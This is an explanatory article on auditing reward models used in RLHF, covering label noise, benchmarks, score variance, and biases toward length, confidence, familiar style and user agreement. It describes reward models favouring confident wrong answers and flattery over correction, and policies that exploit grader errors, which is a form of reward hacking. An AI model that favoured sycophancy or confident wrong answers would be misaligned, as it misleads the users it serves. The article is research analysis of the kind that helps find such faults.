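An accuracy figure doesn't show which comparisons a reward model gets wrong, or whether the model or the label is at fault. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined both questions using 160,800 of Anthropic's published comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested two small open reward models from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The first had trained only on other data, such as comparisons of summaries and of answers to factual questions. The second had trained on the same data plus Anthropic's comparisons, so the difference between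 the two models shows roughly what the second learned from those comparisons.

The team had GPT-4 tag every answer for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the comparisons were meant to teach. The other 17 included eloquence, positive tone and refusal. The researchers then fitted a regression:

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (weight × feature)

Each weight estimates how many points a feature adds when the other tagged features stay the same. The second reward model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The appendices to the 2024 version of *SEAL* list all the weights, including these:

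| Feature of the answer | Weight before Anthropic's comparisons | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| More positive in tone | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Breaches someone's privacy | +0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | +0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Most of the changes are ones Anthropic would have wanted. The largest is for harmlessness, which went from a penalty to the biggest reward in the table. Eloquence lost weight but was still rewarded about three-quarters as much as helpfulness. Coherence and honesty have negative weights, but the honesty estimate depends on a small number of exceptions, because GPT-4 had tagged about 95% of answers as honest.

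The tags are also a weak point. The researchers retagged 1% of the data with two smaller language models, and the new tags largely matched GPT-4's for harmlessness and coherence. For eloquence and tone they matched poorly, and in some cases not at all. The weight on eloquence may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4 in particular tags it.

Agreement with the raters rose from 57% to 74%. Revel and colleagues divided the comparisons according to whether each reward model had sided with the rater. They also worked out which answer GPT-4's tags favoured, using only helpfulness and harmlessness:

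| First reward model → second | Share of comparisons | GPT-4's tags favour the rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

The second reward model disagreed with the rater on 26% of the comparisons, including 8% where the first had agreed. It had trained on these comparisons, so the 74% agreement rate probably overstates how often it would agree with raters on new ones.

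The 34% in the third row suggests that many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4's tags matched the reward model's choice about two times in three. If the labels were right and the reward model had failed to learn them, the tags should have matched the raters' choices most of the time, as they did in the first two rows. If GPT-4's tags identify the better answer 86% of the time, and their errors are independent of the reward model's, bad labels would account for about 72% of the cases in the third row.

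That estimate is probably too high, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. Both models learned from large amounts of text and may have learned the same standard for a helpful answer, a possibility that Revel and colleagues raise. The percentages also leave out the 73% of comparisons on which GPT-4 gave both answers the same two tags and so showed no preference.

Other evidence from the study points to noisy labels. The reward model tended to disagree with raters when the answer they rejected was eloquent, helpful or harmless, or when the one they chose contained insults or sexual content. When the researchers read pairs, they often could not tell which answer was better. GPT-4 tagged 78% of the chosen answers and 70% of the rejected ones as helpful, so there was often little difference to learn from.

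The reward model had faults of its own. The team told another language model to reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by roughly a tenth when the rewording made the chosen answer less positive in tone or the rejected one more positive. Changes in eloquence and coherence had no clear effect.

### What the benchmarks measure

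Held-out accuracy is a poor way to compare reward models from different developers, because each developer holds out different data. Benchmarks test every reward model on the same questions. *RewardBench* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) was the first to come into wide use. It has prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. Scores soon became very high. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a reward model with only 3 billion parameters at 90.9%.

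Some of that success may have come from easy tests. Benchmark designers often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. To prevent this in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) usually had GPT-4o write both answers and made sure that one contained an error. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says it illustrates entanglement. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

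RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "easy" because the correct answer has the more elaborate style, three are "hard" because the wrong answer does, and in the other three the styles match. The best reward model in October 2024 scored 70.1% overall, with 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the matched ones and 46.6% on the hard ones, where random guessing would score about 50%.

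*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also made the task harder, by giving most of its 1,865 prompts one good answer and three bad ones, so that guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts are previously unpublished requests that real users sent to chatbots, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. They test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

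A sixth set, called Ties, has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also has to avoid scoring some correct answers much higher than others, since training a chatbot with a reward model that strongly favored "red" would produce one that never says "green".

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The two scores were also less closely correlated for outside reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They take this as a possible sign that developers had been tuning their models to the first benchmark.

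Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One uses the Chatbot Arena votes described above. The other has 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks, and 32 attempts at each by the same language model. The errors therefore arise naturally from a language model, as they would in training, rather than being planted.

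| Benchmark | What counts as the right choice | Score from guessing | High score by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The better of two answers | 50% | 90.9% (listed in 2025) |
| RM-Bench | The correct one of two answers, in varied styles | 50% | 70.1% (2024) |
| RewardBench 2 | The good one of four answers, in most sets | 25% | 84.1% (2025) |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, votes | The answer the user voted for | 50% | 66.6% (2024) |
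| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | The answer that passes an automatic check | 50% | 69% (2024) |

Only the fourth row measures agreement with ordinary raters, and the noise ceiling applies mainly there. The other rows use answers that a person or program has checked, so they can reveal when a reward model has learned its raters' mistakes, which held-out accuracy cannot do. But they mostly cover questions with a definite right answer, so they provide little evidence about whether a reward model matches its raters' preferences in advice or poetry.

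The 84.1% average also hides large differences. The reward model in question scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 66.3% on following precise instructions.

Both of the newer tests were still in use in 2026, though not always in their original form. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses RM-Bench with its three levels of difficulty. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the Ties questions out of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 500 of the remaining questions to develop its method, so its averages are not comparable with the figure in the table.

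### Whether a better score means a better policy

Developers care most about the chatbot that training produces. Frick and colleagues directly tested the link between reward models and the chatbots they help train, using nine popular reward models that had done well on RewardBench. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the team used its preferences to train a separate copy of Llama by direct preference optimisation. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024, including votes on three models without this training for comparison.

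The best copy reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original language model. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the copy would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with the reward model that led RM-Bench that autumn, and another with by far the largest reward model in the group, which had 340 billion parameters.

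Accuracy on the human votes predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it came from the best of many measures the team compared. The negative result for RewardBench is partly due to selection, since all nine reward models came from the top of its rankings and had similar scores. The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the trained policies also came from the same website, so the study shows that a reward model that predicts users' approval tends to produce a chatbot that users approve of. If those users overlook confident errors, as the raters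 in earlier studies did, that would not show up in the correlation.

Liu and colleagues reported a weaker correlation for RM-Bench, 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They compared only four reward models, each on mathematics, code and safety, and even the higher correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The largest study, by Malik and colleagues, tested two uses of reward models. They first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose, as measured by standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning on the same language model, which had an average test score of 54.1 before this training.

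| Reward models used | RewardBench 2 score | Test score with best-of-16 | Test score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the Tulu family, made bad on purpose with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on different kinds of prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
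| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tests, so a reader should compare figures only within a column.)

The benchmark identified the deliberately bad reward models. Among the nine sound models in the first row, however, benchmark scores did not predict policy scores. The model with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the model with the highest, 68.7, produced a policy that scored 59.8. The three models in the last row had the best benchmark scores and chose the best answers in best-of-16, but reinforcement learning with them barely improved the policy. The gap remained when the team reran the training with a weaker KL penalty.

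Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a network from the same family as the policy, instead of downloading the reward model. They identified a mismatch between the two families as the most important factor, but did not establish why it causes harm. It is unlikely that the reward models ranked the policy's first answers poorly, because they had picked well among answers from the same policy in best-of-16.

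### The "accuracy paradox"

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. They trained reward models to judge whether answers to factual questions were relevant, factual and complete, and stopped training at different points to get a range of accuracies, such as 64% to 77% for factuality and 49% to 69% for relevance. They used each reward model to train small T5 language models. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy, and the researchers suggest that the most accurate ones cause the policy to overfit.

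The evidence for this is thin. The final answers were graded by three other reward models, not by people. These graders had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the best of the reward models being tested. A policy may therefore score well by exploiting a grader's errors, or score poorly even though its answers are good. The authors also acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one family of language models and one reward model design.

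Still, they observed that on relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more varied scores during training than the most accurate one did. That variation is a better explanation than overfitting for why accuracy might fail to predict results.

### Why the spread of scores matters

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

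To illustrate the difference, suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often and almost never writes C. A is the best answer, and C, which is gibberish, is the worst.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs in the right order | Variance on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward model | 1.00 | 0.99 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Less accurate reward model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

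Nearly all of the accurate reward model's score range separates sensible answers from gibberish, which the policy already avoids. At the start of training, the push from B towards A is proportional to the gap between their scores, so it is a hundred times stronger under the less accurate reward model. Training for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy under the accurate reward model favours A over B by only about 1.1 to 1. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred would help in principle, but developers commonly bring reward models to a standard scale before training, which would undo the multiplication.

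Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time training needs to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 / (variance)^(1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model scores one good answer far above everything else. The second proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every possible answer, which no language model does, and both assume that training can calculate the ideal adjustment exactly.

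The researchers therefore tested the idea on real language models. They used an existing high-quality reward model as the reference and trained five reward models on its preferences. They made a sixth by squeezing the reference scores closer together without changing their order. Because the order was unchanged, the sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. They then used each of the six to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model.

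Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the reference reward considerably more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in reference reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training with one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the reference reward directly.

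The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed reward model, which Razin and colleagues included to make their point, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. They say the relationship can differ with another set of reward models. Accuracy also matters more the longer training lasts. With an inaccurate reward model, the reference reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, which is the beginning of over-optimisation. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most but did not produce the best policy, because too many of the model's preferences were wrong.

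This account fits the split that Malik and colleagues found. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, and a benchmark that measures ranking should predict the result well. Reinforcement learning needs a good ranking and also enough distance between the scores of the answers that the particular policy tends to give. In the second experiment, which of the four reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained. Malik's team did not measure the variance of their Llama-based reward models, so low variance is only a possible reason those models did poorly.

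Even accuracy depends on which model wrote the test answers. One of Razin's five reward models was trained entirely on answers from other language models. It ranked 76% of pairs correctly on answers of that kind, but only 59% on answers from the policy it was about to train. Another, trained entirely on the policy's own answers, ranked 63% correctly on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's. The first would have scored higher on a public benchmark, but the second was more accurate on the policy's answers, and its scores for them had twice the variance. A developer can check both accuracy and variance before training by collecting labels on a sample of the policy's answers and measuring how far apart the reward model's scores for them are.

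## Whether reward models favour length, confidence and familiar style

A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still reward features that nobody intended it to reward. *SEAL* used a regression to estimate how much various features add to a score, but the answers it compared also differed in other ways. Matched pairs, which are built to differ in only one feature, test that feature's effect more directly.

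### How a matched-pair test works

The auditor takes a set of prompts and answers and rewrites each answer to change one feature, such as its tone. The reward model scores both versions. The auditor then subtracts one score from the other and averages the differences:

effect of the feature = average of [r(answer with the feature) − r(same answer without it)]

Reward models use very different scales, so an effect of half a point may be large for one and negligible for another. To compare models, auditors often report the share of comparisons in which the version with the feature being tested scores higher.

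The main difficulty is that rewriting tends to change more than one thing. A language model usually does the rewriting, and *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well, whatever feature it had been asked to change. A rewrite can even change whether the answer is right. In an example from *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the original answer correctly works out that if a month begins on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the lengthened version concludes that it is a Wednesday. A reward model should give the longer version a lower score because its conclusion is wrong, but the test would attribute the lower score to length.

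Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. Suppose a gloomy film review full of typos scores 1.0, and a cheerful rewrite with the typos corrected scores 2.0. The gap combines the effects of cheerfulness and better spelling. To isolate the effect of cheerfulness, the auditor has the cheerful version rewritten to be gloomy again and compares only the two rewrites, neither of which has typos. If the gloomy rewrite scores 1.6, cheerfulness accounts for 0.4 of the original gap and spelling for the other 0.6.

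Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typos fit the first assumption well, because the language model corrects them in either direction. Length fits it less well, because the model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens the answer again, so the two rewrites would still differ in content.

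### Length

Researchers looked closely at length first, because chatbots trained with RLHF wrote noticeably longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone. They trained small language models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains raters' comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD contains pairs of answers generated by a language model, one intended to be better and the other worse.

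The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. If training had mainly improved content, rewards should have risen almost as much within the groups as overall.

| Preferences used | Average length in tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain left when length is equal | Win rate against the untrained policy, learned reward | Win rate, reward for length only |
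|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because answers grew so much during training that few from before and after were similar in length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the share was 15%.

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the most reward to answers of a set length, longer than the policy's usual. The formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have favoured long answers themselves, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length gave answers averaging 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight answers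 from the untrained policy averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged empty repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of the labels for WebGPT, 60% for Stack and 63% for RLCD. But the reward models' scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

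Developers have since tried to train this preference out, and some have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model from OpenAssistant, built on a small network called DeBERTa, and four newer ones, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The test used school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer that a language model had expanded to about 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

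| Reward model | Correct answer is short | Correct answer is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and did well only when the correct answer was longer. The newer models do worse when the correct answer is long. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong answer higher on 19% of problems when the correct one was short, and on 44% when it was long. Fein and colleagues checked that the short answers were correct before expanding them. If the expansion sometimes introduced mistakes, as in the calendar example, part of this increase in errors would be justified.

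An auditor who looked only at correlations would have reached the opposite conclusion about the newer models. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, all five models' scores correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.61). But these correlations combine answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may often have been better.

The overcorrection may also be limited to unusually long answers. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each mathematics problem from one language model, the four newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and 0.03), while the older model's correlation was 0.30. Sampled answers to the same problem may seldom differ in length as much as those in the matched test, where one answer was nearly three times as long as the other. The newer models could still penalise a policy that had learned to write very long answers.

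### Confidence

To test whether reward models favour confidence, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with the same answer prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They used four sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and each question had one correct answer.

A reward model can reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hesitant correct one. But it should still score the hesitant correct answer above a wrong one, and it should score a wrong answer higher if it admits doubt. The reward models often failed to do either. Adding the hesitant words to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9 points for the older model and between 23 and 31 for the newer ones. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hesitant correct answer above a direct wrong one only 46% of the time.

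When both answers were wrong, the same model scored the hesitant one higher 2% of the time on MMLU. The other reward models generally scored the direct version higher, although AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the hesitant version on one of the four sets.

This preference for direct answers hardly weakened on questions where the reward model ranked a wrong answer first. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. The preference might be defensible if it depended more on whether the model could identify the correct answer. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked whether the reward models favoured the high label on questions they ranked correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and zero for the worst.

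A policy trained on such scores would get higher rewards for sounding sure, whether or not it was right. The test can't show where the preference came from. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues often missed errors in assertive answers, so a reward model might learn this preference by predicting its raters accurately. Another possible source is that careful writers in its training data hedged less often on easy questions.

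### Position and familiar style

Fein and colleagues also varied the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which should not affect accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the reward model and the questions, though their summary gives the range as 2 to 28%. The older model had the largest deviation and was most accurate when the correct option came last. The newer models tended to favour the first option over the last. Their deviations were at most about 5 points on MMLU but reached 17 on mathematics.

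Few developers train chatbots on multiple-choice questions, but the effect of option order also appeared when the options were listed in an ordinary sentence. On mathematics problems in that format, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn the same bias when choosing among options that a user has listed.

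Style is harder to isolate, because nobody can list everything that makes a text read like a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured it indirectly. They used ten language models to calculate how predictable each answer was, and compared each model's figure with the median of the other nine. An answer that is unusually predictable to one model presumably resembles that model's own writing. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores on 4,800 answers.

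The average size of the correlation was about 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in the answers' rankings. For particular language models the correlation was larger, at 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

This evidence is weaker than a matched pair would provide, because answers that resemble Qwen's may be better, and because the calculation pools answers to 2,400 different prompts, whose scores are not strictly comparable. The results also give little evidence that a reward model favours the style of the language model it was built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B was built from Qwen3-8B, but its correlation with that model's style was only 0.06, compared with 0.24 with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

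### What reward models memorise

More direct evidence that reward models use authorship comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different random selections of raters, so that each comparison was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. For each comparison, they calculated

memorisation = average probability of the rater's choice when trained on it − average probability when not trained on it

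If the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the comparison and 0.4 when trained without it, the difference is 0.5. The model has learned that comparison, but the rest of the data would not have led it to the same choice. Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which comparisons the model could get right without training on them and which it had to memorise.

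One of the two datasets, PRISM, has answers from 21 different language models. Which model wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors. The reward models' input didn't include this information, so they must have picked up on habits of style. They predicted raters' preferences well when the preferred answer came from a generally popular language model, but much less well when it came from an unpopular one, unless the training data had included that comparison.

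This shortcut works on average because some language models do write better answers than others. But during reinforcement learning, every answer comes from the same policy, so recognising which model wrote an answer doesn't help. The reward models in this study did worse when one language model had written both answers. This could also partly explain why one of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained did much better on other models' answers than on the policy's.

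In the second dataset, one language model had written all the answers, and the reward models instead did poorly on unseen comparisons from people with no education beyond secondary school. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorised something about how the data was collected. Perhaps these people also wanted different things from a chatbot. Either way, a reward model trained only on the first round would have served them badly.

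The reward models also relied on length and compliance. They could predict the rater's choice in unseen comparisons when the rater had preferred the longer answer or the one that complied with the request, but they had to memorise the cases in which the rater preferred a shorter answer or a refusal. A policy's new answers are never in the training data, so the reward models score them by the simple rule of favouring length and compliance.

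These results are associations, and the estimates for comparisons left out of training rest on only five runs each. The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter language model. A smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions, but much larger reward models might differ.

### Typos, synonyms and translation

Changes that should make no difference can also affect reward models. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten such changes, five to the prompt and five to the answers. Using pairs of better and worse answers from RM-Bench, they calculated the probability each model gave to the better answer, σ(r(better) − r(worse)), before and after each change.

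They then tested whether the average fall in this probability could be due to chance. If a change has no systematic effect, each pair is as likely to show a rise as an equally large fall. The researchers flipped the signs of the differences at random many times and counted how often the average was at least as extreme as the real one. If this happened in 9 of 999 random trials, the p-value would be (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.01. With 26 models and ten changes there are 260 tests, and about 13 would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so their method includes a correction for repeated testing.

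The table gives the number of reward models with a significant fall on ordinary chat questions.

| Change | Applied to | Reward models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Answers | 22 |
| Synonyms | Answers | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation, expansion and formatting together | Answers | 11 |
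| Headings and other formatting | Answers | 9 |
| Lengthening | Answers | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 |

Skywork-Llama-8B, which led RewardBench 2, was affected by six of the ten. Reward models were much steadier on mathematics, where translation affected five of them, and on code, where it affected four.

A lower probability means that the scores of the two answers moved closer together, which would weaken the training signal, but the reward model may still rank the same answer higher. The low figure for lengthening doesn't conflict with the results of Fein and colleagues, who made only the correct answer longer.

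The rewrites cast some doubt on the second row. In Zang and colleagues' example of a synonym change, the original calls flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish, "roast beef", and the rewrite leaves the mistake out. Worse answers in RM-Bench usually differ from better ones by a single error. If the rewriting often removed that error, the two answers would have become closer in quality, and the reward model's lower confidence would be justified. One example can't show how often this happened, so someone would have to check the facts in the rewritten answers before treating the results for the 20 affected models as evidence of a fault.

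Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, using both ordinary and altered prompts and answers. Reward models with larger falls in probability produced worse policies when trained on the altered material (rank correlation −0.88). The team had deliberately chosen five steady and five unsteady reward models, which makes a strong correlation easier to find.

### When a surface feature is a fault

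A longer answer may be more informative, and Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate. Fein and colleagues don't expect reward models to ignore length either, but they hold that length alone should never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

Holding correctness fixed in this way makes some errors clear. Scoring a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one is an error, whatever tone the raters prefer. The order of the options in a question can't make an answer better, so it is also an error if that order affects the score.

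Correctness doesn't determine which of two correct answers should score higher. A child who is stuck on a mathematics problem may want a 477-word answer, while a teacher checking the result may want one line. Training can still magnify a small difference between the two answers' scores. For a poem or advice about a friendship, there may be no correct answer to hold fixed when comparing responses.

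In those cases, an auditor can show the same matched pairs to people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), using pairs made by the double-rewriting method. They tested four reward models on features including length, lists, jargon and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three people judging each pair. They measured how often a reward model's preference differed from the majority judgment.

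For lists, the reward models disagreed with the human judges only about 15% of the time, as both strongly preferred answers with lists. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the judges more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The vague answers made many broad claims where technical questions called for a few specific ones. Each feature was tested on 100 pairs, so these figures could be off by up to about ten points, but the difference between lists and jargon is far larger.

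Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with expertise, so people could choose those answers without liking the jargon. In the matched pairs, which add jargon without expertise, the judges liked it much less than the reward models did. This suggests that the reward models had learned a correlate of what people wanted.

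Human judgments of matched pairs can't settle every case, because the judges may share the raters' blind spots. A preference for lists is a matter of taste, and a company that wants more prose can change its instructions to raters. But if the judges prefer a confident answer because they haven't noticed that it is wrong, their agreement with the reward model is no evidence that the score is right.

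## Whether reward models favour agreement with the user

To test whether a reward model favours agreement, an auditor keeps the answers the same and changes what the user says in the prompt. Preferences for length or confidence can be detected by rewriting the answer, but agreement depends on what the user has said. A reward model that scores "Canberra" above "Sydney" as the capital of Australia should still do so when the user adds "I think it's Sydney". If the order flips, the reward model favours sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users instead of correcting them when they are wrong.

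*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to document the behaviour systematically. Users introduced themselves as holding certain views on topics such as politics or philosophy, then asked a multiple-choice question. Larger language models repeated the user's view more often. The team suspected that flaws in human preferences were the cause. But according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), those results showed that large models already agreed with users before RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased the tendency nor removed it. A reward model that clearly penalised such answers should have reduced it.

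### What raters' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause in the labels. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A feature counts as +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The researchers then fitted

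P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of (weight × feature))

This regression predicts the raters' choices, whereas the similar one in *SEAL* explains a reward model's scores. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%).

A response's agreement with the user's beliefs and its truthfulness were among the best predictors of whether a rater chose it. Agreement remained a strong predictor when the researchers left out part of the data or one of the other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better.

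No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but training can magnify an effect of that size. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the reward model's fitted scores for the two answers differ by about 0.24, and training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 11.

The regression gives agreement a single weight, averaged over users who were right and users who were wrong. Truthfulness has a separate weight, but the formula only adds the two effects, so it can't show whether raters valued agreement less when the user was wrong.

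### Flattery against correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. This reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared three kinds of reply:

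- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction that explains why the user is wrong
- a flattering answer that argues persuasively that the user is right.

The reward model scored the flattering answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but on the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true.

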